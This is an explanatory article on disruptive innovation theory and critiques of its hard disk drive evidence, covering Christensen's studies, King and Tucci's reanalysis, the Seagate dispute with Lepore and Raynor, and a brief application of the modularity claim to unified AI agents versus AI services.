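# Tests and critiques of disruptive innovation theory, its disk drive evidence and its use in AI forecasts

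## What does disruptive innovation theory claim?

Disruptive innovation is a management theory about why leading companies lose their markets to newcomers. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed it in the 1990s to explain why some companies fell behind firms with far fewer resources even though they listened to customers, spent heavily on new technology and were praised by analysts for their management. In outline, he argued that the newcomer starts with a product that the leading firm's customers consider worse, though it is cheaper, simpler or more convenient. The newcomer sells it to people whom the leading firm neglects, and improves it until the leading firm's own customers switch. In this account, good management is part of the cause, because a company that follows its best customers has little reason to build a product they do not want.

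Christensen first studied the makers of hard disk drives and told their history in a 1993 article. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower brought the idea of disruption to business readers in the *Harvard Business Review*, and *Explaining the Attacker's Advantage* (Christensen and Rosenbloom, 1995) gave an academic version. He and Bower also wrote a 1996 paper on how customers steer a firm's investments. Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) made the theory famous. Its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), written with the consultant Michael Raynor, added a claim about how firms put products together.

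The vocabulary then spread much further than the theory. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, searched for terms such as "disruptive technology" in publications from 1993 to 2016 and found them in 133 management articles and 66,773 general-interest ones. Most people now use "disruption" for any upheaval in an industry, which is broader than what Christensen meant.

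### Sustaining and disruptive innovation

The theory compares incumbents with entrants. An incumbent is a firm already selling the previous generation of a product when a new one appears. An entrant is a firm whose first product in the industry belongs to the new generation. The labels apply to one generational change at a time, so an entrant in one change can be an incumbent in the next.

A sustaining innovation improves something existing customers already value. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) gives the fifth blade in a razor as a small example. In a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), Christensen gave the telephone industry's move from analogue to digital equipment as a large one. A disruptive innovation, in his sense, is a product that starts out worse on the established measure, gains a foothold elsewhere and improves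 until it takes mainstream customers.

An invented example shows how these terms differ from their everyday meanings. A company called Halden sells dishwashing machines to hotels and restaurants, which judge a machine by how many plates it washes in an hour. Halden's engineers spend ten years developing a machine that cleans with ultrasound instead of hot water. The technology is radically new, but the innovation is sustaining because it gives Halden's existing customers more of what they already pay for. A newcomer called Pell builds a countertop washer from household appliance parts. It handles about a fifth as many plates at a tenth of the price. Hotels don't want it, but food-truck owners who have been washing by hand do. Pell is on a disruptive path even though its machine uses no new technology.

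Pell may also go bankrupt, either because its washer never gets fast enough for a restaurant or because rivals undercut it in the food-truck trade. Christensen and colleagues say that a company can be disruptive without succeeding, and they cite the many internet retailers of the late 1990s that took a disruptive path and failed. They also argue that Uber succeeded without being disruptive to taxis, because it launched in San Francisco mostly among people who already hired rides, and many of them thought its service was better than a cab.

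Writers use "disruption" both for the completed process, in which mainstream customers have switched, and for the path of a firm that has only begun it. A forecaster who reads that a product is "on a disruptive path" therefore learns where the product started and whom it serves, but not whether mainstream customers will switch to it.

### The chain of claims

Stated as a chain, the theory comes to five claims:

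1. Incumbents improve their products along a trajectory, adding to the performance that existing customers value.
2. That improvement overshoots what many customers can use.
3. An entrant arrives with a product that is worse on the established measure, and finds its first buyers in a low-end or new-market foothold.
4. Incumbents have the ability to respond, but their value network gives them no reason to.
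5. The entrant improves until its product satisfies mainstream customers, and the incumbents lose.

Others divide the theory differently. Christensen and colleagues count three components in the 1997 version, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* uses four elements. Separating the parts matters more than how many there are, because an industry can support one part of the theory but contradict another.

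A trajectory is the rate at which performance rises on a measure that buyers care about. In Christensen's example, Intel raised the speed of its processors by about 20% a year between 1979 and 1994. The performance customers can use also rises, but usually more slowly. Overshoot occurs when performance rises faster than customers can use it, so they stop paying for more. In the 2004 talk, Christensen recalled typists who had to pause while an early Intel 286 chip caught up with them. By the time he spoke, Intel's 3-gigahertz processors were much faster than most business users needed.

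He added two qualifications that make the theory harder to test. The line for "what customers can use" represents the median buyer, but no product satisfies some buyers, and a basic one is enough for others. Customers may also keep buying better products after they stop using the extra performance. Rising performance is therefore not enough to show overshoot. A researcher also needs evidence of how much performance customers use, or of what they will pay for the next improvement.

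Suppose the number of plates per hour that a typical restaurant can use grows by 3% a year, while Halden's dishwasher improves by 10% a year and Pell's by 30%.

| Year | Typical restaurant can use | Halden's machine | Pell's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 700 | 150 |
| 2 | 849 | 847 | 254 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,025 | 428 |
| 6 | 955 | 1,240 | 724 |
| 8 | 1,013 | 1,501 | 1,224 |

Halden's machine falls short of the restaurant's needs at the start, meets them after about two years and then exceeds them. Pell's machine becomes good enough a little after year seven, when it is still slower than Halden's. The central point of the argument is that Pell's machine has to meet the restaurant's needs but never has to match Halden's. The date depends heavily on the assumed rates of improvement. If Pell's machine improved by 10% a year instead of 30%, it would take about 25 years to become good enough.

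Entrants get those years of practice in a foothold, which is their first market. A low-end foothold consists of existing customers who are offered more performance than they need. Discount retailers started with such customers. A new-market foothold consists of people who did not buy the product before. Christensen and colleagues give the example of photocopiers. Xerox served large corporations at high prices, while school librarians and other small users made do with carbon paper until new firms introduced personal copiers in the late 1970s. Christensen at first considered only the low-end foothold and added the new-market foothold later.

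A low-end foothold requires overshoot first, because it relies on customers whose current product gives them more than they need. In a new-market foothold, a librarian with carbon paper will buy a cheap copier whether or not Xerox has overshot anyone's needs. Overshoot matters there only later, when the copier's maker goes after Xerox's own customers and they have to decide whether the cheaper product is good enough.

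### Why incumbents would stand by

Older theories attributed the failure of leading firms to difficult technology, managers' blind spots or inertia. Christensen attributes it instead to motive, which depends on a firm's value network. This network is the customers, suppliers and cost structure that determine which projects look worthwhile to the firm. Two firms with equally good engineers can rank the same project quite differently because they belong to different networks.

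His best illustration, in the 2004 talk, came from Andy Grove, Intel's chairman, who had told him how Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading maker of minicomputers, fell. Digital sold a typical machine for about $250,000 and needed gross margins of about 45% to cover selling, training and support. In the early 1980s its managers had proposals for larger computers, which would sell for $500,000 at a margin of 60%, and for personal computers, which would sell for $2,000 at a margin of 40% in the best years, falling to 20%. One of the larger machines would bring in $300,000 of gross profit, as much as 375 personal computers would at the 40% margin. Grove thought Digital's engineers could easily have designed a personal computer, but the company's existing customers had no use for one.

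This is thin evidence because it covers only one company, whose fall was explained afterward by an executive from another. It does show that lost sales are not enough to confirm the claim. If incumbents tried hard to build the new product and could not, they lacked the ability, and a different theory explains their failure. If they built it promptly and kept their customers, they had a reason to respond.

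Christensen and colleagues give two reasons for this lack of motive. A firm depends on its customers for money, so their wishes limit what it can do. The firm's process for allocating resources also favours projects with high margins and large, identifiable markets, even when senior managers have said they want to enter the new market.

Because a firm's motive depends on its value network, the same technology can be disruptive to one firm and sustaining to another. The internet let mail-order and catalogue retailers make more money in the way they already did, while shops could not use it to lower their costs. Whether a technology is disruptive also depends on which customers a firm chooses. In the 1950s the American manufacturer RCA put transistors into products for the market it already served with vacuum tubes, while Sony put them into pocket radios for teenagers and only later into televisions.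 On this view no technology is inherently disruptive, so its specifications alone cannot show whether it will be.

### Why entrants would move up

Christensen and colleagues argue that competition pushes entrants out of their initial foothold. Several similar entrants usually share the foothold. While incumbents still sell to the same customers, their higher prices leave the entrants room for a profit. Once the incumbents move towards richer customers in pursuit of profit, the entrants can undercut only each other. Some fail. The others, also seeking profit, improve their products and move upmarket, where they again face competitors with higher costs.

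Disruption takes time, and the theory does not specify how much. According to the same article, the personal computer maker Compaq took 12 years to match Digital's revenue, while Nucor, which makes steel from scrap in small mills, took more than 40 years to match the largest traditional steelmakers. The article attributes the difference to how quickly the underlying technology improved.

Losing can also mean several things. In their account, an incumbent loses market share first and profits later, and complete replacement may take decades or never happen. Department stores, for example, were still open more than 50 years after the first discount store. Anyone testing the last link has to decide beforehand how much an incumbent must lose, and by when. Whether the incumbent was wrong not to respond also depends on that decision. When Netflix began renting films by post in 1997, it appealed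 to a few groups that the video-rental chain Blockbuster hardly served. If Netflix had kept to those groups, Blockbuster would have been right to ignore it.

### A companion claim about integrated and modular products

*The Innovator's Solution* also makes a claim about how a product's parts fit together. In an integrated product, the parts are designed together because the design of one depends on the design of the other, as the Christensen Institute's *What is Modularity Theory?* (2025) explains. In a modular product, the places where parts meet, called interfaces, are fixed, so different firms can supply the parts. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* (2024) adds that people must understand the fit and function of each part so completely that it does not matter who makes it.

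Christensen and Raynor claim that integrated products win while performance falls short of what customers need, and that modular ones win after overshoot, when performance exceeds that need. They reason that a fixed interface limits the choices of the engineers on both sides of it, which makes the product somewhat worse than it could have been. While customers still want more performance than anyone can deliver, a firm cannot accept that loss. In the 2004 talk, Christensen used this reasoning to explain the early dominance of IBM in computers and of Ford and General Motors in cars. After overshoot, a firm can accept the loss in return for the benefits of modularity. Specialists can each improve one part, and buyers can mix suppliers and pay less. To buy a part from outside, the buyer must still be able to specify which of the part's properties matter, verify them, and predict how the part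 will behave with the rest of the product.

Disruption is about which firms win, whereas the companion claim is about which designs win. Danco (2019), in *Disruption Theory is Real, but Wrong*, combines them into one story, in which entrants use cheap modular technology to win customers who have more performance than they need. Overshoot does figure in both, but either outcome can occur without the other. If Halden, having overshot its restaurants' needs, rebuilt its dishwasher from standard pumps and racks that any supplier can make and kept its customers, modular design would have won without any disruption. If Pell instead took those customers with a sealed machine whose every part it designed itself, an integrated product would have disrupted Halden. Evidence that entrants beat incumbents therefore does not show that modular designs beat integrated ones. Testing that claim requires measuring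 the gap between performance and need, classifying the competing designs, and seeing which prevailed when performance fell short of need and which when it exceeded it.

The Christensen Institute's explanatory page, *Modularity Theory*, gives a weaker version of the claim, in which a product's architecture predicts how quickly customers adopt it but does not determine whether they adopt it. A forecast of which design will prevail requires the stronger version.

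The companion claim is the part of Christensen's work most relevant to the form advanced AI will take. A unified agent is a single general AI system that plans and acts across many kinds of task. AI services are many bounded AI systems that together cover the same work, each doing a defined task such as drafting a contract, checking it or filing it. The unified agent resembles an integrated product, and the services resemble a modular one. If the claim applies to AI, unified agents should lead while AI falls short of what users need, and services should gain once AI exceeds those needs, provided that buyers can specify and verify what each service does. The five-link chain doesn't imply this forecast, since an entrant could displace today's leading AI developers with either a unified agent or a service. The comparison with integrated and modular products is also loose, because a developer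 can sell a dozen bounded services that all run on one integrated model.

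## What did the original disk drive study find?

Christensen studied hard disk drives because companies in that industry rose and fell quickly. A friend had told him that geneticists study fruit flies, whose generations last a day, and that disk drive makers were the closest equivalent in business. A drive stores data as tiny magnetic regions on spinning disks, and a head on a moving arm writes and reads them. Engineers could fit about 50,000 bits on a square inch of disk in 1967 and 1.1 billion by 1995.

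In his 1993 article, Christensen counted 138 firms that entered the industry between 1956 and 1990. Of these, 103 failed and other companies absorbed six. His 1997 book extended the history to 1995. Seventeen firms, all fairly large and diversified, made drives in 1976, and by 1995 all of them except IBM had failed or been sold. Another 129 firms entered during that period, and 109 of them failed. Because newcomers failed almost as often as the established firms, the failure of incumbents is weak evidence of disruption by itself. It is more useful to look at when the incumbents fell behind and in which products.

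Christensen first guessed that technology changed so relentlessly that any firm that stopped keeping up, even briefly, would fail. He called this the technology mudslide hypothesis and collected his data to test it.

### The data and the designs

Christensen's main source was *Disk/Trend Report*, a publication that tracked the industry. He recorded the technical specifications of every drive model that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994. He could then see which firm first used a new technology, how fast the others followed and how much capacity or speed it added. He also interviewed executives and engineers.

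Most of the statistics in Christensen's *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) start in 1976, because few figures exist from before *Disk/Trend Report* began. His analysis of who adopted new designs also excludes vertically integrated manufacturers, which built drives for their own computers. He reasoned that their computer businesses largely decided which drives they made. IBM, for instance, launched smaller drives when its personal computers needed them.

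The main events in the study are changes of form factor, the disk diameter that defines a drive generation. To make a smaller drive, engineers had to rearrange its parts. In an 8-inch drive, a 110-volt motor typically sat in a corner and turned the disks through pulleys and a belt. Designers of 5.25-inch drives replaced it with a flat 12-volt motor underneath the spindle. In its 3.5-inch drive, the start-up Conner Peripherals replaced some mechanical parts with electronics and some circuits with built-in software. The principle of magnetic recording stayed the same, and the components were generally available to any buyer.

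In his 1992 doctoral thesis, Christensen tested whether established firms were worse at this kind of rearrangement, perhaps because their engineers were stuck in an old way of designing. He compared how much performance entrants and established firms got out of equally good components. Individual firms differed consistently, but he found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The 8-inch drives that established firms brought out in 1981 also performed almost exactly like the average entrant's.

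### Three moves to smaller drives

In the mid-1970s nearly all drives had 14-inch disks and went into mainframes, the large central computers of big organisations. Control Data made 55 to 62% of sales to computer makers that bought their drives from outside suppliers. Between 1978 and 1980 Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam and Quantum entered with 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes (MB). Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 MB, so the newcomers sold to minicomputer makers such as Wang and Digital Equipment, whose desk-side machines had no room for a 14-inch drive. These customers paid more per megabyte to get a smaller drive.

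Two-thirds of the 14-inch drive makers never introduced an 8-inch model, and the others did so about two years after the entrants. Christensen writes that every 14-inch maker eventually left the industry. This can be true only of the independent makers, because IBM, which developed the Winchester design that 14-inch drives came to use, was still in the industry in 1995.

Seagate Technology opened the next generation in 1980 with 5.25-inch drives of 5 and 10 MB. Minicomputer makers were asking for 40 and 60 MB. Christensen's figures for typical drives in 1981 show how differently two customers could judge the same product:

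| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

A minicomputer maker would have found the smaller drive four to six times worse on each of the first three measures. A maker of desktop personal computers needed a small drive with a lower total price. In 1980 it was far from clear that many people would ever want a hard disk on their desk or be able to afford one. Seagate and the other entrants found this market by trial and error, selling to whoever would buy. By 1985 half of the 8-inch makers had introduced a 5.25-inch model, and the rest never did. Of the four leading 8-inch firms, only Micropolis became a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives.

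Rodime, a Scottish entrant, developed the first 3.5-inch drive in 1984, but sales stayed small until Conner began shipping in 1987. Conner, a spin-off from the 5.25-inch drive makers Seagate and Miniscribe, took in $113 million in its first year. Nearly all of that came from Compaq, which had invested $30 million in the start-up. The drives went mostly into portable computers and compact desktops, whose buyers accepted less capacity and a higher cost per megabyte to get a light, rugged drive that used little power. By 1988, only 35% of the firms that had established themselves with 5.25-inch drives for desktops had introduced a 3.5-inch drive.

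These shares don't measure quite the same thing, although they look like a steady pattern. The third of 14-inch makers and the half of 8-inch makers are final counts of the firms that moved. The 35% dates from one year after Conner's first shipments, so it leaves out any firm that moved later.

The 2.5-inch drive was an exception to the pattern. Prairietek, an entrant, announced one in 1989 and took nearly all of a $30 million market. Conner followed early in 1990 and held 95% of the market by the end of that year. Prairietek went bankrupt in late 1991. Christensen's explanation is that the laptop makers already buying Conner's 3.5-inch drives wanted lighter and smaller ones for notebooks, so the change was a sustaining innovation for Conner. Entrants took over again with the 1.8-inch drive, which appeared in 1992 and sold at first mainly for portable heart monitors. By 1995, entrants had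 98% of a $130 million market for 1.8-inch drives.

The 2.5-inch drive is valuable evidence because drives shrank as they had before, but the customers stayed the same and the established firms kept their lead. However, it is a single case, and Christensen classified it after he knew the outcome.

### The contrast with component technologies

Christensen found that established firms struggled least with the hardest technologies, the reverse of what the mudslide hypothesis implies. Drive makers had long coated their disks with particles of iron oxide and made their heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. As they approached the limits of these materials, they turned to very thin films of metal. The pioneers of thin-film disks, among them IBM, Control Data and Digital Equipment, each spent more than eight years and $50 million developing them. IBM and its rivals each spent over $100 million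 on thin-film heads.

Established firms led in both. About 60 firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986. Only four tried to gain an advantage by putting thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially. Even ambitious entrants such as Conner preferred to start with ferrite heads and learn the business first.

Money probably explains part of the contrast, since large firms can afford eight years of research, while a start-up can assemble purchased components. But established firms also pioneered cheap improvements, such as a more compact way of encoding data that took drives from double to triple density. Christensen and Rosenbloom concluded that attackers have an advantage in innovations that serve a different, emerging value network.

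### How the trajectories crossed

Christensen used a chart to explain why a firm selling small drives to laptop makers would threaten a firm selling bigger ones to desktop makers. One set of lines showed the capacity that drive makers supplied, and the other showed the capacity that computer users demanded.

Christensen measured supply by averaging the capacity of all models of each form factor introduced in a year and fitting a straight-line trend by regression. He measured demand by fitting a trend to the hard disk capacity that came with the median-priced computer of each type each year. The capacity demanded in desktop computers grew by about 25% a year, while the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50%. The supply trends for 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives were roughly parallel because all their makers could buy the same improved components.

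The move to 3.5 inches shows how the argument works. In 1985 a 3.5-inch drive could hold 20 MB, while desktop manufacturers wanted 40 or 60 MB for their next machines. Starting from the lower of those two figures and applying the growth rates gives:

| Year | 3.5-inch drive supplies | Desktop maker wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 20 MB | 40 MB |
| 1986 | 30 MB | 50 MB |
| 1987 | 45 MB | 63 MB |
| 1988 | 68 MB | 78 MB |
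| 1989 | 101 MB | 98 MB |

The lines cross in late 1988, the year Christensen also gives. At the same rates, they cross in 1991 for a customer who wanted 60 MB in 1985.

Small drives could begin to replace large ones before they held as much as the typical customer needed. The median mainframe came with about 130 MB in 1974, and that figure grew by 15% a year to about 600 MB in 1985. An 8-inch drive that held 60 MB in 1981 and improved by 40% a year would have held about 230 MB by 1985 and would not have caught up until around 1990. Yet by the mid-1980s 8-inch drives were replacing 14-inch ones in the cheaper mainframes. Those machines needed less storage, and their buyers also had reasons other than capacity to choose the smaller drives. Rising sales had pushed the cost per megabyte of 8-inch drives below that of the larger ones, and vibration disturbed the position of the head less in a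 small drive.

"Demand" on this chart means the storage that came with buyers' computers. The chart therefore shows that small drives caught up with the storage in a typical computer. It supports overshoot less directly, because high prices could have slowed growth in the capacity people bought even if they would have used more.

### Seagate, Conner and the pull of existing customers

Christensen's best-known example from the industry is Seagate, which had opened the 5.25-inch market. In early 1985, two years before Conner shipped its first drive, Seagate's engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes. The marketing staff and senior executives opposed the project, arguing that buyers wanted more capacity at a lower cost per megabyte and that a 3.5-inch drive could never beat a 5.25-inch one on cost.

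The marketers then showed the prototypes to the customers they knew, such as IBM and resellers of full-sized desktop computers. These customers had little interest in a 20 MB drive that cost more per megabyte. The program manager lowered his sales forecast, and the executives cancelled the project because they expected the same engineering effort to earn more on new 5.25-inch models.

Seagate returned to the 3.5-inch drive in early 1988, when the industry had already sold nearly $750 million worth of them. Observers told Christensen that by 1991 Seagate had sold almost none of its 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. It shipped many of them with frames so that they would fit into desktops built for the older size. In this account, Seagate understood its own customers but still missed the new market, though other researchers dispute how much it ultimately lost. Christensen doubted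 that Seagate had initially delayed for fear of cannibalizing sales of its older drives, because the first portable computers were an additional use for drives.

In *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, Christensen and Bower (1996) built a general model from the disk drive industry's history. They combined research on how firms allocate money and staff with resource dependence theory, which holds that customers limit what a firm can do. In their model, a project needs impetus, meaning people inside the firm who will push for it. They argue that projects for powerful customers gain impetus, while projects whose customers do not yet exist get too little support and funding.

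Middle managers do much of this sorting. They decide which proposals to send up, and they have a career incentive to back the ones that promise large sales. They also decide whose work comes first after executives have approved a project. At Control Data, engineers assigned to the 8-inch drive were repeatedly called away to fix problems with new 14-inch models for mainframe customers, and the company reached the 8-inch market three years late.

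Much of this comes from people looking back. Christensen interviewed Seagate's former head of marketing in May 1992, seven years after the prototypes, when everyone in the industry knew that 3.5-inch drives had succeeded. The model also predicts that a firm could escape by giving the new product to people who do not depend on its old customers, and in the 1997 book Christensen offers three companies as support:

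- Control Data developed its 5.25-inch drive in Oklahoma City, away from the Minneapolis staff who served its main customers. It arrived two years after Seagate but made a profit, and at times held 20% of the market for higher-capacity 5.25-inch drives.
- Quantum largely missed the 5.25-inch generation. It owned 80% of Plus Development, a separate company that some of its employees had started to sell 3.5-inch drives to personal computer users. When Quantum's older business collapsed, Plus's executives took over the parent.
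- Micropolis made the change from within. Its founder, Stuart Mabon, said that keeping enough people on the 5.25-inch drive took all of his time for 18 months.

These examples illustrate the mechanism well, but Christensen chose them because they succeeded. Without a count of the separate units that failed, they cannot show how much separation improved a firm's chances. Quantum is also hard to classify. Christensen regards the company that emerged as essentially new, but judged by ownership, it was an established firm that survived.

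In the 1997 book, Christensen also reports that entrants that began in new markets were more likely to build large businesses than those that began in established ones. This fits his theory, but the firms chose their own markets, and a new market that later booms will raise the revenue of almost any firm that entered early. Separating these influences would require a statistical model that compared similar firms entering at similar times. Christensen used regression to draw his trend lines and a significance test to compare designs, but his case that disruption brought down the leading firms rests on counts, charts and company histories.

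## Were the established disk drive makers displaced?

Andrew King and Christopher Tucci, both then at New York University, built a statistical model of the industry using data from the trade publication that Christensen had used. Their paper, *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), covers all 174 firms that made a hard disk drive between 1976 and 1995. It includes computer makers that built drives for their own machines, a group Christensen had left out of part of his analysis.

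They compare two opposing ideas about how a firm's past sales affect its entry into new markets. One is that habit and loyal customers hold a firm back, so the more it has sold in existing markets, the less likely it should be to enter a new one. The other is that selling drives teaches a firm skills it can reuse, and its managers know this, so a more experienced firm should be more likely to enter. Christensen's account holds only if the first idea is true and the firms that stayed out were capable of succeeding.

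### Which established firms moved to the next size?

King and Tucci first used a logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of an existing drive maker changes the odds that it starts making the next size of drive in the following year. The model combines the moves to 8, 5.25 and 3.5 inches and has 988 observations, each covering one firm in one year when it could still have moved. King and Tucci stopped counting entries once sales of a new size had peaked, because a firm that buys up the production of an obsolete drive is not really entering a market.

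The study measured experience by adding up a firm's yearly sales of earlier drive sizes on a logarithmic scale, giving older sales less weight, and comparing the total with that year's average. The coefficient on experience was 0.62, with a standard error of 0.24, so one standard deviation more experience multiplied the odds of entry by about 1.9. A firm with a 10% chance of entry in a given year would have had about a 17% chance with that much more experience. The effect remained significant when the study included only American firms and when it measured a firm's technology differently.

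Having moved to a new drive size before did not make a firm more likely to move again. The estimated effect was negative, though only weakly significant, and King and Tucci suspect it reflects weak firms that had struggled through the previous move and lacked the resources for another. Firms were also less likely to move to 3.5 inches than to the earlier sizes, with odds about 28% of those for the 5.25-inch move, other things equal. This fits Christensen's finding that few makers of desktop drives had a 3.5-inch model by 1988. King and Tucci suggest a different reason from his, that large long-term contracts with computer makers may have shut some suppliers out.

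These comparisons are all among established firms. The model of entry excludes start-ups such as Conner, because they began with the new size and had no earlier market to move from. The model is good evidence that experienced incumbents moved more readily than inexperienced ones, but it cannot show whether newcomers then beat both groups.

### How much did firms gain by moving?

Nobody can observe the same firm both entering a market and staying out of it, so researchers have to compare firms that entered with firms that didn't. A simple comparison would mislead if the stronger firms were the ones that entered. King and Tucci addressed this problem with a method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979.

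They studied the firms that were making drives in the first year of each new size. This gave 174 observations, coincidentally the same as the number of organizations, though a firm can appear more than once. The firm entered the new market in 87 of them. One equation predicts entry from a firm's characteristics. Two others predict its later sales of old and new sizes combined, one for firms that entered and one for firms that stayed out. Each sales equation includes a correction for unmeasured strengths that might have affected both the decision to enter and later sales.

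The counterfactual comes from putting one group's characteristics into the other group's equation. For a typical firm that entered the 5.25-inch market, the entrants' equation predicts later sales of about 87,000 drives. With the same experience, size and technology, the equation for firms that stayed out predicts about 6,000. King and Tucci did the reverse for a typical firm that stayed out:

| Typical firm | Predicted sales with entry | Predicted sales without entry |
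|---|---|---|
| Entered the 5.25-inch market | 87,000 drives | 6,000 drives |
| Stayed out | 18,000 drives | 3,000 drives |

Experience raised later sales both for firms that entered and for those that stayed out. The proportional increase was larger for firms that stayed out, but their sales started so low that firms that entered gained many more drives. King and Tucci infer from what firms did that managers recognised the value of their firm's experience and entered when they could use it. The data contain nothing about what managers thought.

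The second row of the table seems to support Christensen, because firms that stayed out would also have sold more by entering. King and Tucci are cautious about calling this a mistake. Their estimates leave out the cost of entry, and if all these firms had entered together, they might have made the market unprofitable for everyone. Some may also have lacked the money to enter. Counting drives instead of dollars probably exaggerates the gain too, since a 5.25-inch drive sold for less than an 8-inch one.

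The statistical correction is another weakness. King and Tucci used the same list of characteristics in the entry and sales equations, with no factor that affected entry but not sales. The correction therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how the unmeasured influences are distributed. It turned out to be very small, but this offers little reassurance because the method did not have a good chance of detecting hidden strengths. The gap for firms that entered is more than fourteenfold, so its direction is probably right even if its size is not.

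King and Tucci's result describes the average firm, while Christensen was interested in the leaders. They tested the top five firms from each earlier size separately and found no significant sign that these were slower or less likely to move to a newer size. With so few leaders, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference. King and Tucci accept that experience may start to hold a firm back once it reaches the top, in which case their study and Christensen's could both be right.

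### The leading makers in 1995

Eight of the ten largest drive makers in 1995 had entered the industry with an earlier size of drive, and five of those eight had started with 14-inch drives. The remaining two of the ten were Samsung and Conner. King and Tucci call Conner an entrant in name only, because its backer Compaq bought 70% of its output for several years.

This seems to conflict with Christensen's count, in which 16 of the 17 firms making drives in 1976 had failed or been sold by 1995. The results differ partly because researchers start from different lists. *Swift and Smart* (Franco, Sarkar and colleagues, 2009) used the same trade publication and counted 39 firms that had entered by 1976. A firm could also have started making 14-inch drives after that year, so the five survivors may not be on Christensen's list.

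Neither count is enough to show whether the established makers were displaced. A list of the winners leaves out all the 14-inch makers that failed. Three of the eight winners were themselves once newcomers, having started with 8-inch or 5.25-inch drives. They were established firms by the time of the 3.5-inch drive, but their success is not evidence that the 14-inch makers survived.

How adoption is measured matters as much. Christensen reported that two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never introduced an 8-inch drive. Franco and colleagues studied a different set of firms and counted a move to any later drive size before 1998. They found that 26 of their 39 early firms, also two-thirds, made such a move. Either figure alone gives the wrong impression of how often the older firms adapted.

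### Seagate's record

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, criticized the disk drive evidence in *The Disruption Machine*, a 2014 article in *The New Yorker*. In a passage quoted in Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*, she wrote that Seagate "was not felled by disruption". Its sales doubled to $2.4 billion between 1989 and 1990, more than those of all its American competitors combined. In 1997, when Christensen's book came out, Seagate was the largest company in the industry, with revenue of $9 billion. She added that most of the entrants he had presented as winners no longer existed.

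In *A Note about Sources*, Lepore (2014) lists disk drive sources that are mostly company histories, press reports and recorded interviews with people in the industry. These can correct the story of a particular firm, but they cannot show how often established firms survived. Her selective list does not mention King and Tucci, whose study would have given her argument a broader base.

StorageNewsletter's *History (1993): Seagate Over $3 Billion in Sales* puts Seagate's revenue for the year to July 1993 at $3.04 billion. Only IBM's storage subsidiary sold more, and most of its output went into IBM's own computers. But some of the growth that Lepore cites came from acquiring Imprimis, formerly Control Data's drive business, whose output was included in Seagate's by 1990. Soon afterwards, Seagate's representative told StorageNewsletter that the company's consumer products had slipped while the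 higher end had held up fairly well. This fits Christensen's description of a firm that did well with its larger drives and badly in the newest market.

Christensen responded angrily to Lepore in an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek, quoted in Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. He accused her of breaking the rules of scholarship and said his later books and articles had dealt with all her points. Electronic Design noted that he did not discuss disk drives, so the interview contains no reply on Seagate.

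Michael Raynor, co-author of *The Innovator's Solution*, gave a fuller defence in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. Lepore had called Christensen's definition of success arbitrary. Christensen counted a firm as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any year from 1977 to 1989, whatever happened to it later. Raynor replied that every definition of business success is arbitrary, because all firms fail eventually, and that Lepore never showed that a different threshold would change the conclusions. He is right on the second point. But the definition does little to show that Seagate lost, because Seagate easily passed the threshold, with sales of $222 million in 1983.

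Raynor also argued that disruption does not have to bankrupt incumbents or continue forever. He describes disruption as a theory of how entrants succeed. Under that description, Seagate's later revenue is not evidence against the theory. But the theory then no longer includes the claim in the 1997 book's subtitle, that new technologies "cause great firms to fail", and anyone who wants to know whether today's leaders will survive needs that claim.

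### How the verdict depends on the measure

How Seagate compares with Conner, which beat it to the 3.5-inch market, depends heavily on the measure used. StorageNewsletter's *History (1990): Conner Close to Be $1 Billion Company* (2019) gives Conner's revenue, and its *History (1996): New Seagate* describes the takeover.

| Measure | Seagate | Conner |
|---|---|---|
| Began selling 3.5-inch drives | Early 1988 | 1987 |
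| 3.5-inch sales to portable computer makers by 1991 | Almost none | A main market |
| Revenue | $2.4 billion in 1990 | $700 million in 1989 |
| Still independent in 1997 | Yes | No, Seagate acquired it in 1996 |
| Revenue ten years after Conner's first shipments | $9 billion, including Conner's former business | None of its own |

Seagate lost if judged by its position in the new market, but won if judged by survival or by revenue ten years later, partly by paying close to $1 billion for the company that had beaten it. A lead in the new market could also be brief. MiniScribe, another early maker of 3.5-inch drives, was the top producer of that size in 1988 and collapsed in 1990 amid allegations of fraud.

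Researchers disagree even about when Seagate recovered. David McKendrick, Richard Doner and Stephan Haggard, in *From Silicon Valley to Singapore* (2000), describe a quick comeback, with Seagate second in unit shipments by 1988 and first in 1991. Mitsuru Igami, an economist at Yale, interviewed people in the industry and concluded that the truth was "in the middle". Igami argues in *Industry Dynamics of Offshoring* that Seagate did not return to the top in drives for desktop computers until it merged with Conner in 1996 and gained Conner's strong 3.5-inch products. By then Conner was in financial trouble because of investments largely unrelated to its main business.

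Seagate's decision to shelve the 3.5-inch drive fits Christensen's account of why incumbents hold back, but the company's history fits much less well with his claim that they then lose.

### Cheap labour in Southeast Asia

Many other established firms did disappear, and smaller drives are only one possible reason. In 1982 Seagate began making components in Singapore, and by 1984 it had moved almost all its assembly there. Singapore's development board advertised that a job paying $5 to $6 an hour in California paid about $1 there. Companies that moved early cut labour from almost 25% of assembly costs to 5%.

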